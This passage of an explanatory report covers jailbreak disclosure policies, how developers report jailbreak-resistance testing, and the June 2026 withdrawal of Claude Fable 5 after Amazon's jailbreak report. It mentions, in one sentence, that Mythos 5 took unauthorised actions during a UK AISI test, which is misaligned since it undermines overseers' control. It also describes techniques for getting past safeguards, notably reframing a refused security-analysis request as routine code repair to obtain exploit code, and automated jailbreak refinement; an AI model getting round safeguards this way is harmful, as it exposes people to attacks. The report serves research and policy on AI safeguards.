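### Deadlines in written policies

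Several organisations have written policies so they don't have to settle these questions from scratch each time. Because of these policies, developers also know what to expect.

Transluce's disclosure policy is the one that deals most directly with jailbreaks. Under it, a security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, be reproducible, be widely agreed to be undesirable, and meaningfully help malicious users in the near term. Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to people in mental distress. When deciding whether to warn the developer about one of these flaws, Transluce considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether the public would be safer knowing at once, since publicity may help people choose a safer product.

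Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, so it excludes a universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, even though that jailbreak may be more dangerous than one a developer can block in a day. Transluce's exception for harmful information probably covers the worst of these cases, but the 60-day limit does not. Leaving them out of the limit is sensible, since a deadline can't make a developer do something impossible, but it also gives developers a reason to argue that a fix isn't feasible.

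Transluce wrote the policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations of AI. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers that Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to December 2025. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find.

Two AI security companies have stricter timetables. HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* normally allows 60 days, but counts from the day HiddenLayer learns of the flaw. If its staff take two weeks to write the report, the vendor has only about 46 days. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 90-day deadline in one passage, but another says Mindgard will publish 30 days after its first report. A developer that receives a report from Mindgard should ask which deadline applies.

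AI developers now also find flaws in other people's software, partly because their models are good at it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) cover these findings, not jailbreaks. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, an example from ordinary security work, gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets that deadline, Trail of Bits waits another 30 days before publishing details, which gives customers time to install the update.

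| Organisation | Flaws covered | Time before publication | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in AI systems, including fixable universal jailbreaks | Generally no more than 60 days after telling the developer | Agreement with a developer that is making a real effort |
| HiddenLayer | Vulnerabilities in other organisations' products | 60 days after HiddenLayer learns of the flaw | Up to 30 days more if a patch is close; 45 days in total if the vendor doesn't respond; sooner if attackers are using the flaw |
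| Mindgard | Vulnerabilities in other organisations' products, including AI systems | 90 or 30 days | Extensions, generally of up to 30 days, for real progress; earlier warnings if attackers are using the flaw |
| Trail of Bits | Vulnerabilities in software | 90 days for a patch, then 30 more | The date of the patch |
| Anthropic | Flaws it finds in others' software | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for the rest | Release of a patch; a compelling security reason |
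| OpenAI | Flaws it finds in others' software | No fixed time | The vendor's consent; attacks under way; an unresponsive or slow vendor; legal duties |

OpenAI's policy keeps findings private by default and usually requires the vendor's consent before publication. This avoids exposing users while volunteers who maintain free software work on a difficult fix. But without a deadline, a vendor doesn't know how long it has and has less reason to hurry. OpenAI reserves the right to publish without consent, for example if the vendor doesn't respond or doesn't act diligently.

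Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own biology bounties have no such right. HiddenLayer also asks for more time than it gives other companies. Anyone who finds a flaw in its products must give it at least 90 days' written notice before telling others.

Fixed deadlines work poorly for the most dangerous jailbreaks. HiddenLayer considers a vendor unresponsive if it hasn't acknowledged a report within 15 days, and then publishes details of the flaws in the vendor's software after 45 days. For a conventional bug, this lets customers protect themselves, but publishing a technique that produces instructions for a chemical weapon would protect nobody. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI about chemical weapons got only an automated reply. A researcher in that position would do better to announce that the company didn't respond and keep the technique private.

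Policies for AI flaws also need to define when a developer has done enough. Mindgard accepts filters and other measures outside the model as fixes, but may keep a case open if a simple change to the prompt gets around them. Many of the fixes that Pliny described in the VentureBeat interview would have been incomplete by this test. If the model needs retraining, Mindgard will consider a longer deadline, provided the developer protects users in the meantime.

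Transluce may give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well. But publishing without notice may leave users exposed while the developer works on a fix, so the exception makes more sense for an embarrassing flaw than for a dangerous one.

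### Evaluators who depend on access

A written policy may have little effect if the evaluator is afraid to use it. Companies often give outside testers early access to models, and Transluce acknowledges that the terms of that access, including NDAs, may prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

Informal pressure on evaluators is harder to prevent by contract. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AEF-1 standard can't stop companies from using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. In one hypothetical example, an evaluator worries that the company won't offer him a job or invite him to test its next model unless his report is glowing. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers.

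In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside AI companies. It called for evaluators to keep full editorial control, to be open about their methods, findings and access, and to receive no payment that depends on what they find. These conditions would make it harder for a company to rewrite an unwelcome finding, but the company would still choose whom to invite next time. The letter also proposed that companies admit several evaluators, which could help because a lenient report would stand out if another evaluator's was harsher.

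### What academic conferences ask

Many jailbreak papers come from academics, who need to publish to advance their careers. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has asked researchers who write about vulnerabilities to explain how they have addressed them or plan to, for instance by telling the vendor. Since 2025 it has also expected researchers to discuss the ethics of their work, and to either share their code and data or explain why they can't.

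Reviewers of a jailbreak paper need enough detail to check the result, and other scientists want to reproduce it, but attackers can also use a complete set of working prompts. Researchers can share the prompts with reviewers and affected developers while leaving them out of the public version.

In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used a checklist to ask authors about possible harmful effects of their work and about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. The safeguards question covers what authors release but not whom they should warn first, so it suits a team releasing a dangerous dataset better than one that has found a flaw in somebody else's chatbot.

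Conferences have limited power over authors. They can reject a paper, but researchers in this field often post papers online before any conference has reviewed them. By the time a reviewer asks whether the authors warned the developer, the technique may have been public for months.

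## What do the test results published with a new model show about jailbreaks?

When a company releases a model, its launch post often sums up the jailbreak testing in a sentence or two, and the system card gives the details. To interpret that summary, a reader needs to know who attacked the model, how long they spent, how many attempts they made and what the company counted as a success. The definition of success matters most, because a small change in it can reduce the number of reported successes from one to zero.

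System cards also mix tests of single layers with tests of the whole system. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks without the surrounding classifiers and found Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. In a separate test on deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases. Neither test measured how often an attacker would get past every layer at once. Companies test that by having people attack the complete system. For Fable 5, Anthropic used its own red team and outsiders, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

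### Anthropic's result of January 2026

The best-documented claim of this kind concerns classifiers that Anthropic built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that participants in a bounty programme spent 1,736 hours attacking the system and made about 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to more than five of them.

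The paper uses two standards for a universal jailbreak, and that attack met only the looser one. The main result counts only attacks that answered all eight questions, while a footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject. The attack answered six of the eight. CNAS's statement crediting Anthropic with "zero universal jailbreaks" was therefore right only by the stricter standard.

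An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist and counted it as detailed enough if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. If the unprotected model earned 16 points on each question, a jailbroken answer would need eight to pass. A technique that earned seven every time would therefore count as a complete failure, though an attacker might still learn something from the answers.

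An "attempt" was a single query, not a finished jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues excluded accounts whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, because their owners might have been using the free access for something else. The totals average about 114 attempts an hour, so many were probably slight variations or came from scripts.

The team had tested three earlier versions in much the same way.

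| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | Attacks that answered more than five of eight questions | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The rate of serious breaks fell from about 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, which is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The team also replaced half of the questions before testing the last two versions. The stronger achievement may be that the final version flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, so it did not resist attacks by blocking large numbers of harmless requests.

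### What 198,000 failures can prove

If every attempt has the same chance, p, of answering all eight questions, and no attempt affects another, the chance that all 198,000 fail is (1 − p)^198,000. This equals 5% when p is about 1.5 in 100,000. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. The rate is therefore below about 1.5 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same answer.

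Even under these assumptions, the result doesn't rule out that a determined attacker could succeed. At the upper limit of 1.5 in 100,000, an attacker would need about 46,000 attempts for an even chance of success, fewer than a quarter of the number in the test. If the attack that got the model to answer more than five questions counts as a success, the upper limit rises to about 2.4 in 100,000.

The assumptions are also wrong, because attackers learn from each failure and improve their next attempt. British and American government testers have automated this process. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one of their systems, which improved a weak jailbreak until it was universal. Once an attacker has a finished technique, most further attempts will succeed, so an average over the earlier failures is useless for predicting the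 later success rate.

The third version in the table shows how misleading the calculation can be. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without getting answers to all eight questions, which would put the success rate below about 0.5 in 100,000. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same version. The experts needed automated tools and a lot of effort, but a serious attacker might have the tools and make the effort.

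Counting attackers makes more sense than counting attempts. If 100 people working separately had made the 198,000 attempts, their failure would show with 95% confidence only that a similar person had less than about a 3% chance of success. With 20 people, the limit would be 14%. If 1,000 people of the same ability then attacked the released model, a 3% chance each would mean about 30 successes, and the first to succeed could share the technique with everyone else. System cards would be more useful if they gave the number of serious participants and how long the best of them spent, rather than only the total number of attempts.

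### The claims about Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours and that outside red teams had not found one either, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan, had two parts. Red-teamers attacked Fable 5 in a private competition, and in a public one they attacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, behind similar safeguards. The public competition had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, but these tested a system that was similar, not identical, to the released one. It used the same classifier as Fable 5, but the component that reads the model's internal activity had been trained on Opus.

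This result isn't comparable with the one from January. The earlier participants had to get answers to questions about weapons. The participants in this test had to make the model carry out hacking tasks, some of them long, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not the model's lack of skill. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once.

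Anthropic also made a more modest prediction in the system card, that the classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Unlike a count of zero, this gives customers an idea of how much resistance to expect, and outsiders can test it.

For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That alone doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that the company rated below critical, so readers can't compare it directly with the claim for Fable 5.

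### What UK AISI found

UK AISI had much more success than the bounty participants. The table covers its tests of safeguards against hacking in three models released in 2026.

| Model | What UK AISI achieved | Time taken | Situation at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in tasks with many steps | Six hours | OpenAI had updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version |
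| Fable 5 | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks, but no reliable way to complete them | A few hours for the questions; about two more days for the steps | UK AISI was still testing, and Anthropic planned further improvements |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of which worked on long tasks | Often within hours | OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks; UK AISI expected to find similar ones |

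UK AISI warned against concluding that Fable 5 is the strongest of the three, although the results suggest it. The institute had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it did not consider the hours a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness or comparable with its tests of other models. It was also working on changes that might have made the attack succeed on complete tasks.

These times may overstate how quickly an ordinary attacker could do the same. While testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the classifiers' decisions as they happened, the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced. Ordinary attackers see none of this and risk losing their accounts, but they have no deadline, and many of them can work on the same model after its release.

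Quartz (2026) reported that when Anthropic launched its new models, it included UK AISI among the testers who had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak. UK AISI did not call its Fable 5 jailbreak universal, and the technique could not reliably complete long tasks, so the claim is defensible under Anthropic's definition. Still, anyone who read only the claim would not learn that government testers had, within hours, obtained answers about finding and exploiting software flaws.

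OpenAI's other tests of GPT-5.6 produced better results. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one powerful chip for 80 years. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best attack from these searches and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none.

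That last figure applies to an attack OpenAI had already studied. Similarly, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked all the verified, high-severity hacking jailbreaks from its other outside tests. Such results show that a company responds to what testers report, but not how many techniques remain. UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that there were more to find.

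The time testers need to jailbreak a model is still a better measure than whether they succeed. By 2025 Davies and his colleagues at UK AISI had broken every system they tested, but the time they needed for some developers' models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), which suggests that resistance depends mainly on how much work a developer puts into safeguards. To track progress, the same testers would need to attack successive models with similar access and the same definition of success.

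### Who may publish the results

Most of what the public knows about UK AISI's jailbreaks of these models comes from the developers. By November 2026, UK AISI had listed a post on its blog about GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, but none on the safeguards of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic printed UK AISI's own statement in its system card, including all the caveats, while OpenAI summarised the findings in its own words. Both companies deserve credit for publishing results that made their safeguards look weak, but readers can't tell what OpenAI may have left out of its summary.

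A developer can also skip a test entirely. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5. The reason is unclear, but it may be partly that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AISI test.

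In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

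A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally). Each publishes independently on agreed subjects, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both arrangements fall short of the full editorial control that the open letter on embedded evaluators called for in September. A company can reasonably delay a report until a jailbreak is fixed, or remove a working prompt from it, but it would not be reasonable to remove the figure for how long an attack took. How much the reports can disclose therefore depends largely on how narrowly the companies define "confidential". Evaluators could help by marking where a company has cut something.

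Evaluators also depend on a company's staff to explain its systems and point out weaknesses. A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely staff can do this. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

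The three researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

These accounts conflict over why OpenAI acted, but the researchers' fear could be justified even if the company's version is correct. A company needs rules about what employees may share with outsiders, but employees who are unsure what the rules allow are safest telling an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing what its staff may discuss with the four organisations it has since invited in.

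## How did a jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026?

On 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Amazon's chief executive told the US government that his company's researchers had jailbroken the model. The next day the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the model off for everyone for nearly three weeks. These events began with a short experiment on insecure code. Officials considered the result a threat to national security, Anthropic considered it a minor lapse, and an outside expert who read Amazon's report thought the model had behaved as it should.

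### Mistrust before the release

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In April Anthropic gave Mythos, an earlier model that was exceptionally good at hacking, to a few vetted companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this programme, Project Glasswing, further damaged the administration's trust in Anthropic. The government approved a list of 111 further organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

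According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Some officials therefore wanted these controls before anyone reported a jailbreak.

An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release. In FOX Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources say officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order. Anthropic's side says it gave the government several notices of the release date and heard no objection. But the review process did not exist yet when the model came out, as The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government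 crackdown* points out, so Anthropic had no settled procedure to follow or break.

### Pliny's claim and Anthropic's denial

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

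Pliny the Liberator soon announced a jailbreak, with screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which leaves the separate classifiers working. It said some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak had to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

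### From Amazon's researchers to the Treasury

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business, AWS, began selling access to Fable 5 on launch day (AWS, 2026). That week, Amazon's researchers found a way to get security information that the model's safeguards should have withheld. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that it was unclear exactly when Amazon did so and why it had been testing the model.

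Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that it happened almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. But in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a government request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had made a general request for comments and Jassy happened to give his on that call.

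At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, though what they had found is not public.

The White House asked the NSA to review the vulnerabilities. Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reported the agency's reply that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed. Officials told Politico that they now had "proof".

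### The order of 12 June

On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with senior officials, who wanted the model withdrawn. They gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it, but accounts differ on when. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials set the deadline in a phone call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no explanation beyond a "national security threat". A source close to the company told FOX Business that the deadline came in the first call, but did not say when that call took place. Herrera and Nolan also place the deadline before the written order. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began with the order, at about 5:20 p.m.

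The earlier time is more likely, because The Decoder was summarising other outlets and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, which rules out a 90-minute grace period. In both versions, the models were still online when the deadline passed, at either 2:30 p.m. or 6:50 p.m.

The two sides also dispute what happened on the calls. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate, while a person close to Anthropic said officials had never asked and had only set a deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix anything. In Politico's own account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise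 to pull the model. Officials could reasonably have heard that as a refusal, even if Anthropic reasonably saw it as the least a company should ask before recalling a product.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Amodei called Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, and said this effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

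### What Amazon's researchers had done

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which Katie Moussouris published on the website of her company, Luta Security. Moussouris is a disclosure specialist who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, and Anthropic had privately asked for her opinion of the report. The researchers used open-source programs with catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to examine the code for security problems, but it repaired the code when the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming work. They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs worked.

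Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This may be the same kind of output as a script that tests a security repair. Such a script often tries the attack and checks that it fails, so running it on the unrepaired program would show the attack succeeding. Security specialists call such a demonstration a proof of concept. Amazon's concerns centred on Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, according to people familiar with those concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

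Moussouris argued that the researchers had not bypassed anything. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she said helping with this work was the most valuable thing a model could do for them. She concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. But Kahn noted that the model had to find the flaws to repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

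Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, but she said it was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that administration officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", but that label has no bearing on whether her description is accurate.

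Officials described a far more serious finding, telling FOX Business that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sacks wrote that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon", and that he found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak that let people use such a weapon could not be serious (New Kerala, 2026).

Anthropic responded by giving the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Many, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5.

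In *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (Axios, 2026), Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. He said nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug. He added that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

Stamos organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". SC Media reports that it went to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. The signers asked them to lift the controls, arguing that other models could do what Amazon had reported and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. More than 40 people had signed by that evening and nearly 150 two days later, including security executives from Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signers knew what existing tools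 could do, but Moussouris wrote that colleagues who shared her concern had not yet read the report. Their support is therefore good evidence that the reported abilities were common, but weak evidence about the rest of the report.

The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker almost nothing new, but it can't show what the same technique would have done with harder code. If Fable 5 had used the technique to find a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find, the government would have been right about the technique, even though Amazon's examples were easy. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Anthropic nor the government has described testing it on such a flaw.

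### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Fable 5 first refused Amazon's request, then did much the same work when it was described differently, which looks like a broken safeguard. Anthropic's reply depends on the safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block deliberately.

Suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and real harm begins at 70. If the developer blocks only requests that score 70 or more, a disguise that lowers scores by 15 points lets a dangerous request through, because one that should score 80 now scores 65. If the developer adds a margin and blocks everything from 40 upwards, that request stays blocked. The disguise then works only for requests that should score between 40 and 54, which are all harmless.

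Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted that so it could release the model's other abilities widely. A wide margin also makes harmless jailbreaks more common, because it blocks more harmless requests that a jailbreak could unblock. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in this minor category.

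Amazon's finding mostly fits the benign and low-risk categories in the list that Anthropic published in July. Anthropic classes repairing simple or known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. The proof of concept is harder to place, because Anthropic classes the automatic generation of exploits as high-risk and says it blocks it. By that standard, one output may have gone beyond the margin, although every weaker model in the test could match it. Anthropic called the episode a "borderline case", which seems fairer than its statement on the night of the shutdown that it had seen only benign answers and minor findings.

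Outside testers can't see where the margin ends, so when a refusal is followed by an answer, they may reasonably conclude that the model has produced something dangerous. Anthropic explained Fable 5's margin in detail only when the model was about to return, and published its list of permitted and prohibited uses even later. With both documents in June, Amazon and the NSA could at least have argued about which category the finding belonged to.

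### The case for the government's caution

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb. Amazon then reported that the safeguards had failed, although it had strong financial reasons to play this down: it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and was selling access to the model. Government specialists checked the finding and agreed, and other companies were calling with concerns.

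Nobody could know that afternoon how broadly the technique worked. If it was as narrow as Amodei said, a pause would deprive customers of one model for some weeks, but if he was wrong, leaving the model online might let attackers find serious flaws in banks or power grids, which they would still know about after the classifiers were fixed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the argument in legal terms, describing the conservative course as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits afterwards.

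The government may have had another reason. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this is unknown, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this concern when they discussed the jailbreak.

These arguments support a quick, temporary pause better than they support the government's order. The order also cut off Mythos 5, which vetted defenders were using to repair important software. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern behind it. Officials said they didn't regard competitors' models as national security threats, because none had reached Mythos's level. That reasoning makes sense if officials were worried about what a better jailbreak might release from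 Fable 5, but much less sense if they were worried about the finding in Amazon's report, which those competitors' models could reproduce.

Legal opinion was also divided. Lawfare called the likely legal basis "at least facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

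### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Talks stalled on Tuesday, but by Thursday the two sides were working on a deal. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic tried to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made more changes. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

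The main change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and Peng and colleagues found that such defences work less well against modified versions.

The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic has not said how much more often, so outsiders can't weigh this drawback against the 99%. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was exactly the harm she had predicted. She thought it would most hurt organisations that need security help but will never qualify for Mythos access.

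When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws in Anthropic's own test, so for the examples in Amazon's report, the fix sends the user from one model that can do the task to another. It improves security only if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, and Anthropic's account gives no reason to expect that. The classifier did satisfy the government, which was probably enough reason for Anthropic to add it while its best models were offline.

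Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, but it is compatible with the agency's earlier demand for more changes, since testers can think well of a system overall and still want one gap closed. If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, the shutdown is harder to justify.

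### A report without a channel

Amazon first told the developer privately, as coordinated disclosure recommends. Telling the government as well did not breach that norm, because it is not publication, and officials may need to know about a serious flaw before the public does. The problem was that a chief executive then described the report by phone to a cabinet member, and the technical review started only when senior officials were already alarmed. The June executive order provided for a government clearinghouse that would probably sort such reports, but officials were still setting it up.

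Anthropic argued against the recall without being certain that it had read the right report. It complained in its statement of 12 June that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and referred to a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. An ordinary coordinator would have checked the finding, sent both sides the same evidence and helped them agree on a date for the fix.

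Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published the evaluation.

The parties had no shared definition of a jailbreak, which made the dispute worse. The White House took the word to mean that the safeguards had failed. Amodei told officials that this bypass was specific and did not carry the same risk as a broader jailbreak. Moussouris thought the word did not apply, and coined "Defense Oriented Prompting" for what the researchers had done. Anthropic also used the term inconsistently. In response to Pliny, it had said that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something dangerous.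 Amazon's finding would not have met that definition, but within days Anthropic was calling it a "narrow potential jailbreak".

The word "jailbreak" probably made matters worse. It suggests that something dangerous has escaped, whether the model has described a nerve agent or repaired a known bug. A report that Fable 5 had helped to fix flaws that a much cheaper model could also exploit would have sounded less urgent to a Treasury Secretary. But the word can't fully explain the order, because officials complained at least as much about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company could have avoided the order if it had paused access and not dismissed the finding as isolated.

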